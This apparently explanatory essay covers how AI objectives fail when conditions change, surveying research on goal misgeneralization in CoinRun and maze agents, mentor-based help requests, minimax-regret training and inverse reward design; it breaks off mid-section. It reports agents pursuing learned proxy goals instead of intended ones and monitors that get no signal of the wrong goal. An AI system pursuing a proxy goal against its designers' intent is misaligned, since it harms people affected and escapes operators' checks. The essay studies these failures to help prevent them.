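# Keeping an AI system's objective sound when its environment changes

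## What an AI system's objective is, and what can change around it

An AI system's objective is what its designers optimise it to achieve, usually a number that they want to be as large as possible. For a chess program, the number might be games won, and for a chatbot, it might be a prediction of how much people will like its answers. Designers choose and test the number under one set of conditions, but the system then works under others. Its surroundings differ, its behaviour changes as it learns, and its users may come to judge that behaviour differently. These changes can turn a sound objective into a poor one even if the number is still defined and computed in the same way.

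An AI system's true objective is what its designers or users actually want, which they rarely write down in full. A proxy objective is a measurable stand-in that agrees with the true objective in some conditions but not in others. For example, suppose a delivery robot carries parcels across a closed warehouse and its operators score it on speed. They also want the parcels unbroken and bystanders unhurt, and probably much else that nobody has thought to mention. Speed is therefore a proxy, and it agrees closely with the true objective in a warehouse without people. If the company then moves the robot to a housing estate with pedestrians and still scores it on speed, the two agree less well, because driving faster can now injure someone.

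### States, policies, rewards and regret

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system improves its score by trial and error. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the terms with a thermostat. The state is the room's current temperature, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, such as "heater on below 70". At first the thermostat switches more or less at random, and over many trials it settles on the actions that brought reward. For the robot, the state covers its position, load and surroundings, and the actions are steering and braking. The reward function, which is the rule that scores each state or action, counts minutes.

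Training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average total reward over a run. Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

A proxy can match the true objective in one environment and diverge from it in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true objective gives 10 points for a delivery, subtracts 1 point per minute, and subtracts 50 for hitting a pedestrian. The robot can follow a fast policy that takes four minutes or a careful one that takes six. In the warehouse, the fast policy earns 6 points and the careful one earns 4. On the estate, the fast policy hits someone on one trip in ten, which lowers its average score by 5 points to 1, while the careful policy still earns 4. The operators' proxy, 10 points minus 1 per minute, gives the fast policy 6 points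 in both places.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define regret as the shortfall in expected return against the best policy for the same situation:

regret(policy) = return of the best policy − return of this policy

The fast policy has a regret of 0 in the warehouse and 3 on the estate. Return alone would be a worse guide than regret, because it also falls when the job gets harder for every policy. If snow adds three minutes to every trip, each policy's return falls by 3 points but its regret stays the same.

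### Learning a reward from comparisons

Nobody can write down a rule that scores a chatbot's answers the way a thermostat's rule scores temperatures, so developers collect comparisons in which people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A network called a reward model learns from these choices to predict which answers people prefer, and developers use it as the reward function. Training a policy to score well on it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The prompt serves as the state, the whole answer is the action, and the reward comes once, at the end. Lambert also notes that ordinary reinforcement learning treats the reward as a fixed part of the environment, whereas in RLHF the designer builds the reward model and can rebuild it.

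The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. When A scores 1 point more than B, e^−1 is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 gives a probability of about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training uses the formula to infer rewards from recorded choices. The penalty for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer that people picked. If the model scores that answer 1 point above the other, the penalty is 0.31; if it scores it 1 point below, the penalty is 1.31.

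The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on game-theoretic preference learning, points out that Bradley–Terry also confines RLHF to preferences that fit a single score and are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A group's preferences may not be transitive. In majority votes, the estate's residents might prefer a fast robot to a quiet one, a quiet one to a cautious one, and a cautious one to a fast one, and no three scores can represent all of these preferences.

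### KL divergence

RLHF starts from a model that already works, and developers want to know how far training has moved it. Their usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy P and a reference policy Q, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over outcomes x of P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

The formula takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each outcome has become, then averages those logarithms using the new probabilities. For example, suppose the robot either drives on or gives way at a crossing. If the old policy drives on half the time and the new one 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(1.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.2), or about 0.37. If the probability of driving on instead rises from 1% to 41%, also a change of 40 points, the divergence is 1.22. The divergence is 0 when the policies are identical and tends to be largest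 when the new policy often does what the old one hardly ever did. It is not a true distance, since swapping P and Q in the first case gives 0.51 instead of 0.37.

During training, developers subtract β times the divergence from the reward, where β is a number they choose. With β at 0.5, the penalty for moving from 50% to 90% is about 0.18, so the move is worthwhile only if it adds more than that to the reward. The penalty is meant to limit over-optimization, in which the proxy's score keeps rising while the true objective falls. It doesn't protect against a change in the surroundings, because a robot that runs its old warehouse policy on the estate has a divergence of zero.

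### What can change

Researchers have used the term "distribution shift" loosely for a difference between the situations a system meets in training and those it meets later. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) sorts shifts by what changes and when. It splits one step of interaction into five parts: the initial state of a run, the system's observation of the state, the action that the policy produces as implemented, the next state, and the reward. A separate mechanism generates each part, and a shift is a change in at least one of these mechanisms. The change may happen between training and deployment, during continuing operation, or both.

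Under this definition, data can look different without a shift. For example, obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule keep producing new scenes, but a shift occurs only if the rule changes, such as when the obstacles start to move at random.

The taxonomy covers much of what can go wrong for an objective, though not all of it.

| What changes | On the housing estate | Place in the taxonomy |
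|---|---|---|
| The situations met | Runs begin among kerbs, prams and parked cars | Initial-state distribution |
| How actions lead to results | People step into the robot's path; wet paving lengthens its braking | Transition dynamics |
| The reward mechanism | The company starts to deduct points for late parcels | Reward mechanism |
| What the system observes | A technician remounts the camera at a new angle | Observation mechanism |
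| The system's own outputs | Further training produces manoeuvres that nobody has scored before; a cheaper chip rounds the calculations | Rounding counts as policy implementation; learning is not a shift |
| People's judgments | Residents who liked the robot in spring find it a nuisance by autumn | None |

Wibowo and colleagues deliberately leave learning out of their taxonomy, because a policy that updates itself has not altered any mechanism around it. This omission matters when the objective is learned, because a reward model fitted to the answers of last month's policy has to score this month's answers, which may be unlike anything in its data. The taxonomy also leaves out preference drift, or changes in people's judgments, because it defines the reward mechanism as whatever produces the reward value. That value can stay the same when residents change their minds, even though the true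 objective has changed.

Some changes are hard for an agent to detect from its observations. In an example from the same paper, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and its camera shows the correct side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera image is mirrored. The agent sees "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so the statistics of its observations would not reveal the change until it moved and the image shifted the wrong way.

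How much a shift hurts performance depends on what changed and on the learning method. Wibowo and colleagues trained three standard methods in a simulated 30-by-30 grid for 250 episodes, changed one mechanism, and continued training for another 150. All three did worse under every change than in runs without one. After the obstacles began to move, DQN scored 0.84 on the paper's recovery scale from 0 to 1, and PPO scored 0.39. PPO scored higher than DQN, 0.73 to 0.53, when the researchers shifted the agent's view by one cell.

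In the same experiment, the researchers also changed the reward. They cut the reward for reaching the target and the penalty for a collision from 10 to 1, and raised the penalty for each step from 0.0001 to 0.1. Relative to the target reward, the step penalty became 10,000 times larger. DQN's success rate averaged 96% over the 50 episodes before the change and 75% over the 150 after it. Results varied considerably across the five runs per condition, so the smaller differences between methods are weak evidence. It seems safe to conclude that a claim of robustness holds for the kind of change tested, and should name it.

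### Failures of capability and failures of objective

When a system's performance falls, it may have lost its skill or be using that skill for the wrong end, and the fall alone doesn't show which. The robot's capability has failed if its wheels slip on wet cobbles and it stalls against a kerb, whereas its objective is at fault if it steers perfectly but weaves through a crowd at full speed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace the distinction to Paul Christiano, who in 2018 called the first kind of failure benign and the second malign. Operators soon notice the stalled robot because it does badly on every measure, including its own speed score, while the weaving robot keeps its speed score.

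It may be impossible to catch the second kind during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that a situation fails to distinguish a proxy goal from the true goal if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. The empty warehouse is such a situation, so training there won't penalize a policy that pursues only speed, however long the robot trains.

The fault can also be in either the operators' score, which serves as the robot's reward, or the goal the robot learned from it. The score may never have mentioned pedestrians. Or it may always have included a heavy penalty for collisions, but the penalty never applied in a building without people, and the robot learned to hurry regardless. In that case the reward was right but the learned goal was wrong, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. The operators would need to rewrite the score in the first case and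 train the robot in places with people in the second. That training relies on the reward being right in the rare situations where the intended and learned goals lead to different behavior, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that real reward functions may be wrong in those same situations.

An accident alone does not show that a robot's objective is wrong. A robot with a sound objective will also drive at people if its camera misses dark clothing at dusk. To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to put a clearly visible pedestrian in front of the robot and see whether it brakes.

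### Monitoring, updating, and acting under uncertainty

Operators can respond in three ways, which they often combine. One is to monitor the system by comparing its score with evidence from other sources, such as complaints, counts of near misses, and trips that a person watches. This works only for harms that somebody thought to measure, and a near miss is counted only after the risk has been taken.

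Developers can update a robot's objective by gathering new evidence of what people want, changing the reward function or reward model to fit, and retraining the policy. Until they finish, the robot runs on the old objective.

The third course is to have the system allow for error in its objective from the start. Designers give it reward uncertainty, an explicit set of possible true objectives, each with a weight. In the earlier example, a robot newly arrived on the estate might put 80% on "only speed counts" and 20% on "pedestrians count too". The fast policy earns 6 points under the first and 1 under the second, an average of 5. The careful policy earns 4 under both. A robot that maximises the average therefore hurries, and slows down only once the weight on pedestrians passes 40%. A robot that minimises its largest possible regret chooses the careful policy immediately, since the fast policy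 risks a regret of 3 and the careful one a regret of 2. Whether an uncertain robot acts cautiously thus depends as much on its decision rule as on the weights. Other designs choose among policies at random, or have the system stop and ask. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention work on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and accept a penalty to consult an expert.

Control engineering, the discipline behind autopilots, has long distinguished two ways of handling changed conditions. In robust control, engineers specify in advance how much conditions may vary and design one fixed controller that performs acceptably across that range. A robot that uses one cautious speed at every site follows this approach. An adaptive controller needs no such bounds. It estimates the changing quantities as it runs and retunes itself using the error, which is the difference between the target and the actual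 result. An autopilot might do this as the aircraft burns fuel and grows lighter, and a robot does it when it adjusts its braking after each skid. In both approaches, the engineer supplies the target, such as a heading or a temperature, and a good controller will hold the system to that target even if it is wrong.

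## Game agents whose learned goal held only in training

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its designers reward the right one. This failure is called goal misgeneralization, and the standard example comes from CoinRun, a platform game that researchers use to test how well agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the left edge of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a single coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can always test agents on new ones.

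### The coin that moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained game agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, each with a coin at the far right, next to the end wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which also ended the level. The agents learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible spot. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the right-hand end.

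The training levels varied widely in layout, which helps explain why the agents' skills carried over, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end therefore earned the same 10 points in every level, so the reward gave the agents no reason to learn one goal rather than the other.

To see how much variety the agents needed, Langosco and colleagues varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so as a benchmark they worked out how often a policy that could not see the coin would miss it. Agents trained without any randomly placed coins missed less often than this benchmark, so they may not have ignored the coin entirely. Agents trained with randomly placed coins in just 2% of levels missed far fewer, and higher percentages reduced misses further.

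Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and averaged the results over ten training runs. Their agents also ran to the end of the level and typically ignored a coin in the middle. When the researchers made the coin invisible, the agents' average reward hardly changed, which suggests that they had been picking up coins by accident. The researchers then retrained agents with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and these agents collected coins in all parts of the level.

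The two experiments varied the coin's position in different ways. In one, only 2% of levels had a randomly placed coin, but it could lie anywhere. In the replication, the coins stayed near their old position but usually lay short of the wall. In both cases, running right sometimes made the agent miss its reward during training. A little variety in position isn't always enough, though. Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese in a maze, first with the cheese always in the upper right corner and then with it in progressively larger regions around that corner. The mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

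### What the agents had learned instead

Researchers can only infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, and more than one goal may fit. The CoinRun agents might have been heading right or heading for a tall wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and every time walked through and kept going right.

The same test showed that two components of the agent had learned different goals. The agent was trained with PPO, which uses an actor to choose actions and a critic to predict how much reward will follow. The critic's predictions guide the actor's training. These predictions were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. The actor had therefore learned to move right from a critic that valued the wall, while the designers were rewarding the coin. Even if a critic learns the right goal,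 the actor it helps train may not.

Langosco and colleagues turned this kind of inference into a definition of goal misgeneralization. They calculate how probable the agent's path is if it is optimising some reward function, and how probable it is if the agent is only a "device" that reacts in fixed ways to what it sees. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward but the first probability is higher than the second. They tested the definition in a small grid world. A policy that walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that wandered at random until it met a memorised path had a probability of 0.07. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds.

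Shah and colleagues use a broader definition that applies to any learning system. They add the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further training would let it do the task well. Without this condition, an agent that had simply lost the ability to collect coins could count as having the wrong goal.

### Other ways for the goals to separate

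An agent can learn a proxy goal even if the proxy and the true goal don't agree perfectly in training, as they did in the original CoinRun levels. In Keys and Chests, a maze game, an agent collects keys, uses up one key for each chest it opens, and receives reward only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where an agent does well by looking for keys. They then tested the agents in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although they needed only half of the keys. Some spent the rest of the game trying to reach the on-screen display of keys they had already collected.

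An agent can also cause the change in conditions itself. In a game by Shah and colleagues, agents earned points for apples and lost points when monsters caught them, and they could pick up shields that destroyed the monsters. Agents trained on 25-step games rarely saw a board without monsters during training. In 200-step games, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step games did not have this problem because they had already played on boards without monsters.

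In another of their games, the agent earns a point for each tree it chops, and trees grow back more slowly when few are left. The agent never stops learning, so there is no separate test phase. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned more points. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and scored almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the lowest regrowth rate to zero, the trees never recovered. Learning from new evidence can therefore correct a goal only if the damage is reversible.

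A capable agent with the wrong goal can do worse than an incapable one. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that chose wrong spheres, the agent followed it and lost points at each one. It scored far below a policy that moved at random, even though it could observe its own past rewards.

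The failure can also occur without reinforcement learning. In the same paper, the researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of sums with exactly two unknown values. In each example, the computer asked for the values before answering. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model first asked "What's 6?" The instructions and examples were correct, but none of the examples showed a case where the model should answer without asking.

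### Which goal an agent is likely to learn

None of these cases shows how to predict whether an agent will learn the intended goal or another one that earns the same reward. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict this from the agent's training history. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, then trained most of them again on another object. They put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first.

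The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave every object a score and computed the probability of each choice from these scores, using the same logistic formula as the Bradley–Terry model. For about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. But in an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so it is unsafe to assume that a rule about colour and shape from one set-up will hold in another.

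Brown and Young also found that goals from the first round persisted after the second, even when the second object had none of the first one's features. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued the shared feature more and the new one less. For example, an agent that first learns to reach red crosses and then black crosses may learn little about black, because going to any cross already earns the reward. Reversing the order of the rounds could change the final preferences significantly. Retraining an agent with a correct reward may therefore fail to repair its goal, since the second round need not erase what the agent learned in the first.

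Brown and Young's prediction method represents the agent's goals with a few numbers and simulates how training would change them. They report good accuracy, including on kinds of training they had not used to fit the method. The mazes are deliberately simple and the objects differ only in colour and shape, but nobody would know which features to list for a robot on a housing estate.

### Having a person choose between two rewards

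If two goals fit the training data, a system could present both and ask which one people meant. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) did this in *CoinRun* with the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE).

The agent first trains on ordinary levels with the coin at the right, and ACE receives examples of situations that brought reward and situations that did not. Each example consists of the last two images and a code for the agent's action. The agent then explores 50 new levels with randomly placed coins, where it receives no reward. It moves mainly right and saves the images from the first 50 time steps. ACE compares these images with the training examples and produces two candidate reward functions. In this experiment, one corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person looks at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picks the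 one that shows success. The agent then trains on the new levels for another 100,000 time steps with the chosen candidate as its reward.

The researchers also built a "prudent" version that doesn't ask anyone and maximises the average of the two candidates. They tested each agent on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | What it had from the new levels | Levels in which it got the coin | Margin over the simple baseline |
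|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline that always moves or jumps right | Nothing | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | Nothing | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE agent | Images without rewards | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent with a human choice | Images without rewards, and one choice between two candidates | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as more than a fourfold improvement on the standard agent, based on margins over the baseline of 16.20 and 3.63 percentage points. The improvement is smaller when measured by missed coins. The standard agent missed 40.87% and the ACE agent 28.30%, a reduction of just under a third. The test does not show how many of the remaining misses were deaths on the way to the coin and how many were coins the agent passed by. In at least one level, the ACE agent turned back for a coin behind it, while the standard agent jumped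 endlessly against the end wall.

The test used so many levels that the differences are much too large to be luck in the choice of levels. But the researchers give only one score per method, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The ACE agent also had extra practice in the new levels. A control agent with the same practice and the "reach the right-hand end" reward would have shown how much of the gain came from practice alone. The scores are not comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline. ACE is also proprietary, so outsiders cannot examine how it forms its candidates.

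The extra training took only 100,000 steps, compared with the original 200 million, which supports the view that the agent's skills were largely intact and its goal was wrong. However, the method works only if one of the candidates is close to the true objective and a person can recognise it from an image. A person can easily choose between a coin and a wall, but would find it much harder to choose between two definitions of considerate driving.

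### Asking a mentor

ACE resolves the doubt about the goal before the agent continues, but an agent could also carry on with its doubtful goal and ask for help whenever something looks unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this on CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained a "weak" agent with the coin at the right and an "expert" agent with the coin in random places. The weak agent then played levels with randomly placed coins, and each time it asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

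The researchers first used five triggers based on the weak agent's own uncertainty. At each step, the agent gives every available action a probability. One trigger made it ask for help when its most likely action had an unusually low probability, and another when the action it had picked did. Two more used the raw network scores behind these probabilities. The fifth used entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly. The researchers set the thresholds from the training levels. For example, with a threshold at the 20th percentile, the agent asks whenever its confidence is as low as it was in the least confident 20% of training steps.

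All five methods performed better than the agent did without help, and they did not differ significantly from one another. But the agent made most of its requests at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely asked for help when it came across a coin in the middle of the level. A threshold at the 20th percentile led to requests on about 20% of steps in the new levels, as it would have in training. The agent was therefore about as confident overall as before, although its goal was now wrong.

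Trinh and colleagues next looked for unfamiliar observations with Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector. It learns to pack the training observations into as small a sphere as possible, and scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. They applied it to the raw images and to the agent's internal representation of them. Using the raw images barely improved on the uncertainty methods, perhaps because a coin takes up very few pixels. Using the internal representation worked better, but they found no link between the requests this triggered and a coin appearing in the middle.

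They then compared these methods with an agent that asked for help at random. For the same number of requests, random asking clearly beat the uncertainty methods and roughly matched the anomaly detector. So the improvement over no help is poor evidence that the agent could detect its mistake, because the improvement may have come simply from letting the expert choose some of the actions. The researchers suspect that random asking did well because it spread requests through the level, so the expert could step in before the agent passed the coin.

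Trinh and colleagues also trained two systems directly on the new levels to decide when the expert should take over, to find out how much better an agent could do. Both far outperformed the other methods. The system that received the raw image called the expert on 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The other system, which received only the weak agent's internal representation, called the expert on 6.1% of steps with a coin present and 13.4% without one. It had learned to call the expert near ledges, where many coins happened to lie. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's internal representation did not include the coin. The agent could earn every reward in training without detecting the coin, so a monitor that relies on the agent's representation gets no signal that anything is wrong.

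These systems had practised on the same levels they were meant to protect against, so they show what is possible but are not a usable method. The study also did not penalise the agent for using the mentor's time, and the agent learned nothing from the mentor's help. *YRC-Bench* (2025) goes beyond CoinRun, comparing 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert across 19 simulated environments. As in the CoinRun study, the agent must judge when to hand over control in unfamiliar tasks without having practised with the expert.

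### Minimax regret and its two theorems

The CoinRun results suggest that designers could prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal by training it on levels where that goal fails, but they usually don't know what the wrong goal will be. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary search for levels in which the agent has high regret. Their main example is another mouse in a maze, where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can choose mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to look for it.

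A level here means one complete maze, including its walls, the mouse's starting point and the cheese's position. A level is non-distinguishing if it cannot separate the two goals, as in the empty warehouse or a maze with the cheese in the corner. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible true return. A maze with the cheese elsewhere is usually distinguishing, but not if the only path to the corner runs through the cheese, because the mouse then collects it anyway.

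Let α be the proportion of C-distinguishing levels in training and β the proportion in deployment, where β > α. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Ordinary training aims for the highest average return over the training levels. No real training run finds the exact optimum, so the researchers allow training to end with any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the highest. They prove two results.

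*Theorem 1.* If returns lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, ordinary training permits a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment but loses more than β × C of the true return there.

*Theorem 2.* If a policy's worst expected regret over all possible mixes of levels is within ε of the smallest achievable, then the policy loses at most ε of the true return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there.

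Suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing, the tolerance is 0.02, 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, and C is 0.5. Consider a mouse that always heads for the corner by a route that misses the cheese if it can. It loses nothing on the other 99% of training levels and at most 1 on the distinguishing ones:

loss in training ≤ 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

This is within the tolerance of 0.02, so ordinary training may stop there. In deployment, the mouse loses more than 0.5 on nine levels out of ten:

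loss in deployment > 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45

Under minimax regret, the adversary can choose distinguishing levels every time, and this mouse's regret on those is above 0.5, which is far too high to be acceptable. A policy that sees the whole maze can in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.02 of that minimum has an expected regret of at most 0.02 on any mix of levels, including the mix in deployment. The bound is the same whether distinguishing levels make up 1% of the training mix or one in a million.

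Theorem 1 shows only that ordinary training permits the bad policy. Whether training finds it depends on which goals the agent learns most easily, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not model. A tighter tolerance of 0.005 would rule out the corner-seeking mouse, which loses more than 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 in training. Theorem 2 assumes an adversary that always finds the worst mix of levels. If the adversary is imperfect, the bound loosens in proportion to what it misses. If the agent can't see the whole maze, the bound must also allow for the regret that no policy could avoid.

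An adversary that chose mazes for low return instead of high regret could keep choosing mazes with no route to the cheese, which teach the mouse nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training against such an adversary can still produce goal misgeneralization.

Whether a regret of 0.02 is harmless depends on what the scale measures. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a shortfall from the best outcome cannot distinguish a merely suboptimal result from a catastrophic one. They propose starting from a baseline, the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Performance below this baseline is harmful, and more so the closer it falls to a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. If the best policy would earn 1 and not deploying the agent would give 0.99, a policy with a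 regret of 0.02 would earn 0.98, which satisfies Theorem 2 but leaves people worse off than if the agent had not been deployed.

### Where regret-based training still failed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games. The cheese was usually in the corner in one game and on a dish in another, where the proxy goal was to reach the dish. The third game was a version of Keys and Chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in deployment. The researchers varied the proportion of training levels that distinguished the true goal from the proxy from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%.

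Ordinary training drew levels at random from this mix. In the corner and keys games, the agents pursued the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of training levels were distinguishing, while in the dish game 1% was enough. So the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is not enough in every game.

Regret-based training used two kinds of adversary. Robust prioritized level replay keeps a store of levels, repeatedly draws new ones from the training mix, estimates the agent's regret on each, and retains those with the highest regret. ACCEL does the same but also makes small changes to levels it has used for training. When 1% of the levels in the training mix were distinguishing levels, every combination the researchers tested avoided goal misgeneralization in the corner game, and some did so with a smaller share. The adversaries usually picked distinguishing levels far more often than random drawing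 would.

Almost every method failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough, although Theorem 2 suggests success at any proportion. An adversary that replays levels can't replay one it has never drawn. In the main experiments, the researchers also restricted ACCEL to changes that could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When they lifted this restriction in a separate experiment, ACCEL prevented the failure even with no distinguishing levels in the original mix.

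The other difficulty is that calculating regret requires knowing the best possible return for a level, which is usually unknown. In practice, researchers estimate regret as the highest return that any version of the agent has achieved on that level so far, minus the current agent's return. Suppose a maze has three chests but the agent has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, the estimated regret is zero, although the true shortfall is two chests, and the adversary discards a level that the agent needs. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. When the researchers instead calculated the best return for each level with a graph algorithm, ACCEL succeeded in all three games at every proportion above zero. This calculation is possible in a small maze but not in most real settings.

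*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) aims to improve estimates of regret for this kind of training. It also restates an earlier guarantee that, under certain conditions on the reward, the agent can solve every solvable level if it and the adversary reach an equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. The guarantee does not ensure that training reaches an equilibrium. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also treats exact regret as intractable in complex environments, and instead chooses levels by "learnability", favouring those that the agent solves only some of the time. This method could fail to expose a wrong goal. A mouse that always ignores cheese outside the corner would almost never solve mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so those mazes might score low on learnability and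 drop out of training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that researchers had not studied learnability as a defence against goal misgeneralization.

### Two assumptions behind minimax regret

Regret-based training assumes that designers can train on distinguishing levels once they have found them. They can do this in a maze game, because the program can place the cheese anywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that simulators and learned models of the world make it possible for a very wide range of situations. That is plausible for conditions engineers know how to vary, such as kerbs and wet paving, but less so for conditions nobody has thought of as variable. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learns to book restaurant tables for its user's social life and keeps booking them when a pandemic starts. To prevent this through training, its designers would have had to simulate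 a pandemic before one occurred.

If no such level is available, improving the training method does not help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers two goals that have exactly the same optimal policies in every training situation but differ substantially elsewhere. It proves that if training can return any capable agent that behaves optimally in those situations, it can return one that pursues the wrong goal. The proof does not establish how likely this is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that such cases call for other assumptions, and cite the work on asking a mentor as an example. That approach still needs much improvement, as the CoinRun agent that asked only after passing the coin shows.

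The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. This holds in the maze games because the program rewards the mouse for reaching the cheese wherever it is. But suppose the designer had only looked at mazes with the cheese in the corner, and had written a reward of 1 for reaching the corner. A mouse that went to the cheese elsewhere would then have high regret under this reward, so the adversary would select those mazes and train the mouse to ignore the cheese. If such mazes were 1% of the mix, ordinary training would make the same mistake in only 1% of its levels. Because regret-based training concentrates on rare situations, it can strengthen an error in the reward as well as a correct signal.

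Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels and still train for safe behaviour there. Methods that infer the true objective from a written reward use a similar idea.

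## A robot that treats its written reward as evidence

Designers write a reward with particular environments in mind, but the robot also applies it in others. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what designers want in the environments they had in mind. In other environments, the robot remains partly uncertain about its objective and can account for that uncertainty when it plans.

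"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The robot behaves well on her test maps, which contain only dirt and grass, but later encounters lava, which Alice hadn't considered. If her reward gives lava a value of zero, a robot that follows it literally will drive across lava whenever that shortens the trip. But a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the test maps, so Alice's choice between the two is no evidence that lava is harmless.

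Hadfield-Menell described a commercial version on the podcast AXRP (2021). A company that makes household robots might fill a warehouse with mock homes and have engineers adjust the reward until the robot behaves well in all of them. Inverse reward design is meant to identify what the robot should still be unsure about when it leaves the warehouse.

### From one written reward to many possible ones

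The method describes a route by its features φ, such as the number of cells of each terrain it crosses. A reward is a list of weights w, one per feature. A route's score is w·φ, the sum of each feature's value times its weight.

The first step is a model of the designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour on the training maps, judged by what the designer truly wants. If w̃ stands for the written weights and w for a candidate for the true ones, then

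P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here φ̃ is the average feature count of the routes the robot takes on the training maps when it follows w̃. The number β measures the designer's skill. When β is zero, the designer picks a reward at random, and as β grows, the designer almost always picks one of the best. The normalising term Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written, so the probabilities sum to 1.

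Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the probability of each candidate once the robot has seen the written reward:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, or the candidate's probability beforehand.

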